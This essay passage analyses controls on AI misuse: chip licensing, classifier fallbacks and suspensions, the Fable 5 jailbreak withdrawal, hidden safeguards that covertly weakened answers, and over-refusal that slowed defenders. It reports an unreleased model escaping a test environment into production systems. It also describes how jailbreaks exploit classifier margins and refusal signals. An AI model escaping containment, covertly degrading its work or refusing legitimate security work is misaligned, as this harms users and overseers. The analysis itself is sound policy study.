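Anyone who stole the secret key that signs licences could issue unlimited valid ones, and destroying every copy of the key could eventually disable all the chips that depend on it, including those in hospitals and banks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes that the licensing body keep encrypted backups in different places, require several independent parties to sign licences together, and use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided equally among ten keys, someone who stole one key could license only 100,000 of them.

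Another danger is that a data centre loses its connection to the licensing body. Week-long licences would let a data centre that has just renewed survive an outage of several days, but they would also let a smuggled chip keep running for up to a week after the body stops renewing its licence.

The political objection is harder to answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would reject remote disabling because it would give whoever held the switch too much leverage over them. A country whose public services ran on licensed chips could lose those services in a trade dispute. Requiring signatures from several countries would reduce this danger, but depending on how many were needed, one country might be able to block an urgent shutdown or renewal.

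Another answer is to build the same fixed rules into every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that whoever sets general rules can't easily use them against one particular owner. But it also describes licences that an authority could refuse to an individual developer, for example after a violation of regulations. An authority that can refuse a licence to a dangerous developer can also refuse one to a political opponent, so a system can't fully combine this power with the protection that general rules give.

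### Harmful work looks like ordinary work

Training a model to design vaccines and training one to design toxins both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip that measures its own activity can record how much it calculates, but the amount is very weak evidence of what the calculation is for.

Supporters of licences can reply that the chip doesn't have to recognise harmful work if it limits the amount of work. That may be enough for a rule about very large training runs, but much misuse is small. The retraining that the Deep Ignorance models withstood used 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes

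6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If a regulator required special permission for runs above 10²⁶ operations, this job would use about one eight-millionth of that limit. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every student project and small business. Making a fake nude image takes far less computing than this job.

People can still judge what a chip is being used for from evidence outside it. An authority could audit a developer before licensing a large run, or refuse to renew a licence after a police investigation. These checks only cover users whom somebody has a reason to examine. They could work for the few companies that train the largest models, but they are much less useful against an unknown person with one chip and an ordinary licence.

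## Services that cut back their functions when they detect misuse

A company that runs a model on its own machines can read each request, the answer and the user's earlier requests, so it is much better placed than a chip to recognise misuse. It can also respond in proportion, for example by withholding one answer or locking out one user for a week, and it can reverse the decision if it was wrong.

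### Six responses, from narrow to wide

AI companies use at least six responses, which differ mainly in how much use they cut off:

1. The service blocks one answer and changes nothing else. OpenAI checks the text and pictures that a user gives its image generator, then checks the finished picture before showing it. If either check finds a violation, the user gets no picture.
2. The service falls back to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, went to the less capable GPT-5.2.
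3. The model refuses more of what a flagged user asks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users who may pose a high risk.
4. The provider suspends a user for a time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a seven-day loss of access for customers who connect their own software to its models.
5. The provider bans a user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the responses to the most worrying accounts.
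6. The provider withdraws a feature from everyone, as xAI did with some of Grok's image editing in January 2026.

Blocking single answers isn't always enough, because a user can build an attack from steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI gives this as a reason to monitor whole conversations and accounts. But the broader the restriction, the more harmless use it blocks when the provider has made a mistake.

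### The limits on Grok's image editing

Grok is xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users prompted it to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexual images, causing an international backlash. xAI first set a narrower limit on image generation and editing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

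On 14 January, X's safety team announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. DW reported that X also stopped users from generating such pictures of real people, but only where the law forbids it. xAI also limited all image creation and editing to paying subscribers so that, according to PBS, it could hold people who abused Grok to account.

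The subscription rule took the tool away from every non-paying user, whatever they wanted it for. Paying users who misused the tool kept it, although xAI could identify them more easily. The rule on revealing clothing was much better targeted. Few people have a good reason to put a real person in a bikini without asking, so the rule blocks little legitimate use, though it would affect a swimwear shop that edits photos of its own models.

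Even a rule that covers everyone needs software that can recognise real people and revealing clothing, so the announcement alone didn't stop the misuse. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that people could still use Grok to undress others. xAI acted only after a public outcry, whereas most of the other responses start when a classifier flags a particular request or account.

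### How OpenAI restricts a request, a user or an organisation

OpenAI began rerouting requests in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. It also used classifiers to detect other signs of suspicious activity, and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. Users could see in their request logs which model had answered.

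At first, these checks applied to whole accounts. A user whose account triggered them could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining a trusted access programme, which loosens restrictions for people whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked. OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases. A user whom the classifier misjudged would then get one weaker answer, rather than losing the better model until they proved who they were.

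Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. If suspicious traffic from such a company passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to any model that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If the company labels each request with an identifier for the person who sent it, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation, so one person's misuse could cut off all the company's other customers. The company has seven days to appeal.

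Some organisations have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these organisations, sometimes partway through the answer. This is presumably because it has less history to judge their accounts by.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI screens its conversations in stages:

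1. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry.
2. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, works out what kind of risk the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is high.
3. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity while it writes. If they find a pattern that tends to precede harmful text, the answer pauses until a separate check clears or blocks it.

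The stricter refusal boundary, by contrast, is part of Astra itself. OpenAI trained the model to follow either of two cybersecurity policies. The standard policy allows many dual-use requests, which could serve defence or attack, and the stricter policy disallows most of them. OpenAI applies the stricter policy to accounts it considers higher risk. Their users can still use Astra for everything else, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

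A trained refusal is only as reliable as the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts were written by AI systems instructed to jailbreak OpenAI's models and were designed to defeat earlier ones. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that system's prompts.

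OpenAI can add monitoring to accounts that repeatedly raise concern, remove their access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, or prompt their users to apply for trusted access. It concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool".

Honest users may also lose a task because Astra has a separate monitor for harmful actions that the model takes without the user's permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through another company's software stops.

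The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, also combines trained refusals with separate classifiers. SecureBio (2026), an outside tester, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards always refused them, so the classifiers had covered a serious gap in the model's own training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

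### Fable 5's categories and safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its classifiers had to block public access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, and penetration testing means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

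| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
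| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, apart from errors |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category, because Fable 5 can't verify from a request that the system's owner has agreed to a penetration test. It therefore blocks these requests from penetration testers as well as criminals.

Where Anthropic draws the line on finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. When a rival releases a better model, anyone can use it to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find before, so Anthropic has less reason to block the search for them. This is sensible for one company, since refusing what a misuser can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every company reasons this way, each new release gives the others a reason to allow more.

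Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests should score at least 60. If the scores were exact, the classifier could block only requests that score 60 or more. But unusual wording might make a harmful request score 20 points too low. Blocking everything that scores 40 or more catches that request, but also blocks the harmless ones that score between 40 and 60.

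The margin also limits what most jailbreaks achieve. In the example, a technique that lowers every score by 25 points would let through requests that should have scored between 40 and 65, most of which are harmless. A request that should have scored 90 would still score 65, well above the threshold.

Real jailbreak techniques don't lower every score equally, and one might work very well on a single dangerous task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly unlock behaviour within the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. By 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

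Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and reports users' complaints. The company can later move the boundary in either direction, and in August 2026 it changed the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

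### What happens after a fallback

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the same system for Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The system sends requests flagged by its cybersecurity classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced AI models to Claude Opus 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic at first covertly weakened answers about AI development, then replaced this with a visible switch soon after launch. If a user tries to extract the model's private reasoning, no model answers.

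In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The next message may then trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a fallback.

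Companies that build on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, the service returns only a refusal. Anthropic charges for some refusals, including those about biology, even when they come before any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Harmless users also pay when their requests are refused by mistake, although the charge applies only where false positives are rarest. Cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block before any output are free.

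The argument for falling back to a weaker model is that a misuser gains little from one that is already available, while an honest user still gets some help. Whether a request triggers a fallback therefore depends on the model's abilities as well as the topic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so biology requests flagged in its conversations do fall back.

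Falling back to a weaker model is a good response to misuse that needs an exceptionally capable model, such as finding a new flaw in a bank's software. It doesn't help against misuse that any model can assist with. If a man asks for a threatening message to his former partner, Opus 4.8 could write it just as well as Fable 5, so the only useful response is to refuse.

Google has published less about what Gemini 4 does with a flagged request. Google DeepMind has a general safety framework, last revised in April 2026. In the MIRAGE tests, Google's image service refused flagged photos outright. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 also passes some requests to a weaker model.

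### Why most flags are false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and can choose between two settings.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 90% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 0.05% |
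| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 900 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2% | 15% |

The strict setting stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or 500 for each extra misuse prevented. The strict setting is better only if the average misuse does more than 500 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon, but not for help with a prank.

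Fallback makes the strict setting easier to justify. If the weaker model gives honest users 80% of the value they would have had, a false positive loses them only a fifth of that value, and the break-even point drops from 500 to 100. But the weaker model may also help misusers. If it gives them half of what they wanted, fallback prevents only half the harm, and the break-even point rises to 200.

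GPT-6 Astra's test results show a similar trade-off. OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with both harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Most people never ask about biology at this level, so Astra should refuse a much smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use, but biologists could find the change very noticeable.

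A provider that suspends users after several flags can catch persistent misusers even with a poor classifier. Suppose it suspends anyone who gets three flags, and somebody needs answers to 20 harmful requests to plan an attack. If the classifier flags only half of harmful requests, the chance that this person sends all 20 and gets fewer than three flags is about one in 5,000. OpenAI's safeguards for biology rest partly on this idea, since the company expects a misuser to need help over many steps. Counting flags doesn't help when a single answer is enough, and it is less effective when someone uses several accounts.

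False positives also add up. A harmless user who sends 100 requests at the strict setting's rate of 0.5% gets at least three flags with a probability of

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.005² × 0.995⁹⁸ ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. If 100,000 harmless users each sent 100 requests, the service would wrongly suspend about 1,400 of them. At the loose setting's rate of 0.05%, it would suspend about two. Making false positives ten times rarer therefore cuts wrongful suspensions by a factor of about 700.

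This calculation assumes that each false positive is independent of the others, which isn't true for people who work in security. Their everyday requests resemble attacks, so someone who gets one false flag is likely to get more. Suppose the average rate is still 0.5%, but all the false positives fall on the tenth of users who work in security. Their rate is then 5%, and each has an 88% chance of suspension. The service would suspend about 8,800 harmless users instead of 1,400, all of them from the group that most needs a model able to find security flaws.

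A service can have a low average rate of false positives and still wrongly suspend a very large share of its users in one profession. Human review before a suspension, which OpenAI promises when it can identify the individual user, should catch some of these mistakes. A provider could also publish separate false-positive rates for security workers and biologists.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

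Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past the safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June, after learning of the report, the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

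Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding. The company had seen evidence of only a narrow jailbreak that found minor flaws, and it argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

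The government had some reason to be cautious. In the first days after such a report, nobody can be sure whether the technique works only on minor flaws or could unlock much more, and a suspension gives people time to find out. But an order based on nationality was a poor fit for the problem, because Americans could have misused the same technique, and most of the foreign users who lost access had nothing to do with it.

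Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. In tests, it found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work.

That conclusion fits the search for flaws better than it fits the demonstration, since Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use. The stronger argument is that someone misusing the model could have got the same code from older models, so the jailbreak added little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers can check it by giving the same tasks to the older models.

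The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, but that figure is little evidence of how the classifier would do against a different technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

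Only the new classifier is an automatic restriction of the kind this section describes. It responds to what a user asks and affects only that conversation. The government ordered the withdrawal by law because a safeguard had a weakness, regardless of what individual users had asked for. Anthropic knew of no harm that had resulted.

Anthropic could withdraw the model and later bring it back with better safeguards because it had kept the weights. The same central control meant that one government's decision took away a tool that customers around the world relied on. Users of licensed chips might lose access in a similar way.

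### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute in June was largely about how serious the jailbreak was, and AI companies and governments had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. OpenAI has also said it is working with other companies on a common rating system.

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

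- capability gain, meaning how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can learn of the technique.

The point total sets a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

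Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right that older models could do everything in the report, the jailbreak reported in June would probably also start at CJS-0. The draft builds Anthropic's main argument from the dispute into the scoring.

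Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a fair way to measure immediate danger, but a government may also want to know whether the same weakness could expose more dangerous abilities later. The reviewers could cover such cases by consistently using their power to raise a level.

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to find that they add little, because a low grade makes it harder to justify withdrawing the model. Government testers or an independent laboratory could repeat the comparison with other models, which is the most important part of the score. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. To prevent another dispute like the one in June, companies and governments would also have to agree on the level at which a government may order a model's withdrawal.

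## Hidden restrictions, mistaken restrictions and exemptions for verified users

Users can usually see when a service refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model. At launch, however, Fable 5 had one restriction that users could not see, on requests for help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic left it out of the launch announcement. Understanding AI noted that the company disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety.

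### Weakened answers in Fable 5

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original wording of the restriction, which applied to work such as designing AI chips or building software that trains large models across many machines. When Anthropic's system detected such a request, it could weaken the answer by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Fable 5 would still appear to help as usual.

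Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been significant. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected about 30% of their traffic. The share would have been smaller if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

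Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's main reason, which was a worry about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equally strong safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but terms do little to stop people willing to break them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that a spokesperson also gave a national-security reason, that the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips.

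At launch, Fable 5 weakened its own answers to the affected requests, and Anthropic began forwarding them to a less capable model only when it reversed the policy. According to the revised system card, the initial safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while it was running, and Anthropic later replaced it with forwarding. The original wording had also stated that Fable 5 would not fall back. Press reports disagree on this point. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, writes that the model weakened its own answers, while Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it defaulted to a less capable model.

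Critics objected to the restriction as well as to its secrecy. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the case of people who think AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

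Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. This answered Lambert's complaint about the secrecy but not Howard's, since Anthropic still keeps for itself a kind of help it denies to others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

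### Whether secrecy makes a restriction work better

The argument for hiding a restriction is that adversaries learn to avoid one they can see but can't learn to avoid a hidden one, so a hidden restriction can be narrower and affect fewer honest users.

Visible restrictions do help adversaries, who learn from each notice that an attempt failed and can use that signal to look for one that succeeds. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which an automated search against Anthropic's classifiers depended on this signal.

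It is less clear that hiding the restriction would deceive a capable adversary. Suppose it lowers the model's success rate on some kind of task from 80% to 60%. A student could not detect the restriction from one failed task. A laboratory that ran 100 such tasks would expect about 80 successes, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 would be an obvious warning. The laboratory would need to know that 80% is normal, however, and as one commenter on the essay pointed out, someone who has never seen the unrestricted model do this work has little to compare it with. Still, secrecy works worst against organisations that can afford a lot of testing, which include any developer of frontier models.

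Anthropic defended its hidden safeguards in a statement that Willison quotes. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives. Narrower targeting is a real advantage. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, and a commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 during a check of the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. But users can't see a hidden restriction's mistakes, so they have to take its low error rate on trust.

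The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its restrictions on hacking and biology, if hiding works better. At least one good reason is that hidden restrictions can mislead legitimate users. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to look for flaws in the hospital's software, and the model deliberately does a poor search. The team may conclude that the software is safe, which a refusal would have given them no reason to do.

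### What users lose when they can't see a restriction

Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they can mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. Anyone working near the restricted subject then has to wonder whether each poor answer was deliberate. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, AI safety researchers hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work counted as frontier development. The safeguards affected 0.03% of traffic, so most suspicions would have been wrong, but users had no way to find out.

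Hidden restrictions also make tests hard to interpret. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, scored 84.3%. Because Fable 5's other restrictions were visible, Anthropic could report that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. If those attempts account for the whole gap, they scored about 18 percentage points lower than they would have without the fallback. An outside tester facing a hidden restriction would see only the lower total and might conclude that the model was weaker than it is.

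Finally, users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The day after the release, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw it switch to the weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. If Fable 5 had silently given a slightly worse explanation of proteins, the reporter would not have known to complain. The essay argues that such complaints have made Anthropic's classifiers more accurate over time, and that a company that hides its restrictions loses this information and much of its incentive to correct mistakes.

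A provider need not publish how its detector works, and Anderljung and Hazell's point about speed cameras is a good reason to keep those details secret. But it can still tell users each time the detector acts. This gives adversaries a useful signal, and the provider has to spend longer on the safeguard or block more harmless requests. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a tool that people rely on in research and engineering.

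### Countermind's conditions for a soft-lock

Schwarz (2025), in *Countermind*, proposes a security design for language models that includes a restriction of this kind and sets out conditions for using it. The system keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each session. Slightly simplified, a score of T becomes

βT + credit for safe behaviour − penalties for suspicious behaviour

after each request, where β makes old credit fade. If the score falls below a threshold, which is 0.4 in the example code, a "soft-lock" replaces the model's answers with less useful ones.

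One mistake could be enough to trigger a restriction. In the example code, a message that fails an integrity check lowers the user's score by 0.5, so a score of 0.8 would drop to 0.3. The check rejects messages that arrive too late, and Schwarz acknowledges that a slow network or a wrongly set clock could cause false alarms.

Schwarz concedes that the soft-lock involves "a level of deception" and asks for four protections:

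- Notice: the terms of use state that the provider monitors for security and may degrade the service if it detects malicious intent.
- Audit: the system records every soft-lock in a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces.
- Appeal: users can challenge a restriction that they think is mistaken, and a person reviews it.
- Proportion: the length of the restriction depends on the detected risk, and it expires automatically.

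Countermind exists only as a design, and Schwarz's performance figures are expectations, not test results. The conditions are still useful for judging real systems. Fable 5's hidden restriction met the notice condition only weakly, because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card but not in the announcement that most people read. Users also had little room to appeal, since they couldn't tell when the restriction applied.

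Countermind has the same problem. Users who had read a general notice in the terms of use still wouldn't know that a particular poor answer came from a soft-lock, so they would have to guess this before they could appeal. The system could notify users when the restriction expires. Adversaries would be notified too, but if the soft-lock lasted for days, each attempt would take them days instead of seconds.

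### Refusals during an emergency

The switch over proteins delayed a reporter by a few seconds. Mistaken restrictions do far more harm when someone needs an answer immediately. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of the security research group Cisco Talos, describes such a case. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. The hosted model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate, so the company switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The switch delayed its response to the break-in.

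Bianco uses "safety penalty" for the friction that such refusals cause defenders, and argues that attackers avoid it because they can choose a model that refuses less. After providers banned some state-sponsored groups, those groups moved their work to models they ran themselves. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, but most organisations lack the expertise. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

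Bianco argues convincingly that the restrictions harm defenders, but less convincingly that they achieve little. If open-weight models were as good as hosted ones, prepared defenders could use them too and would lose little from refusals. Bianco recommends having a fallback ready and measuring how often each model refuses. If hosted models are better, refusing attackers denies them some capability. Bianco says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but even a few months without a model like GPT-6 Astra could matter to an attacker. The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can slow down an investigation, but not how often this happens or how much damage the delays cause.

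Providers mostly accept that their restrictions hinder legitimate use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that measures meant to prevent harm have long caused friction for people acting in good faith. Anthropic's system card says the company prioritised the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

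Users who think a block is mistaken have few quick remedies. OpenAI asks members of its trusted access programme to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. People outside the programme may get only a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply to join. Anthropic likewise directs security workers to its verification programme if Claude blocks their work. An application or a support ticket is unlikely to help during a break-in, so a security team needs its exemption beforehand.

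### How the exemptions work

OpenAI began its Trusted Access programme in February 2026 because a request alone often doesn't show whether the work is defensive.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by the user's level of access. When a user asked for code demonstrating a published security flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the code. It still declined to try the code on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, built a tool to do so. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

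That last request doesn't show who owns the website. Verification gives OpenAI good evidence of who the user is, but OpenAI still relies largely on the user's promise to test only systems they have permission to test.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

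| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and writing exploits, with access to special cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
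| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

Anthropic prohibits verified users in every tier from extortion, election interference and causing physical damage, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

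OpenAI has been especially cautious with Astra. Before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group, including the US government, would get access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities, and that OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour. According to its help page, OpenAI still offers looser restrictions on Astra only through Daybreak Red, but is working on extending them to Blue.

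Both programmes sort people mainly by how dangerous their security work is. A provider could also match each user to the categories of risk that their work requires, so that a verified virologist could ask about viruses but not about exploits. Anthropic moves in this direction in its system card, where it announces a separate programme that gives vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Roland and colleagues' modular training, the academic version of this idea, could build the division into the model itself, so that a thief who took over the virologist's account would gain little help with hacking. However, people whose work crosses categories would need several approvals, and the provider would have to decide in advance where each category ends.

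### The independent researcher

To join Daybreak Blue, an independent researcher who finds and reports flaws in companies' software for a reward has to be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The verification company Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it reviews an appeal.

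These tiers cover much of her work, including confirming that a flaw is real. But however skilled she is, she can't apply as an individual for the tiers meant for writing exploits. Starting a firm might help, because Anthropic accepts a testing firm that has a recent credit, in its own name, in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without that or similar proof, the firm needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. It must also confirm that it has security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices.

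Meeting these rules is reasonable evidence that a firm is what it claims to be, but the rules favour established organisations over talented newcomers. A criminal group with a convincing front company might meet them when a gifted student could not. A cybersecurity programme also does not help an AI safety researcher whose requests Fable 5 misclassifies as frontier AI development.

### The firm that promises privacy

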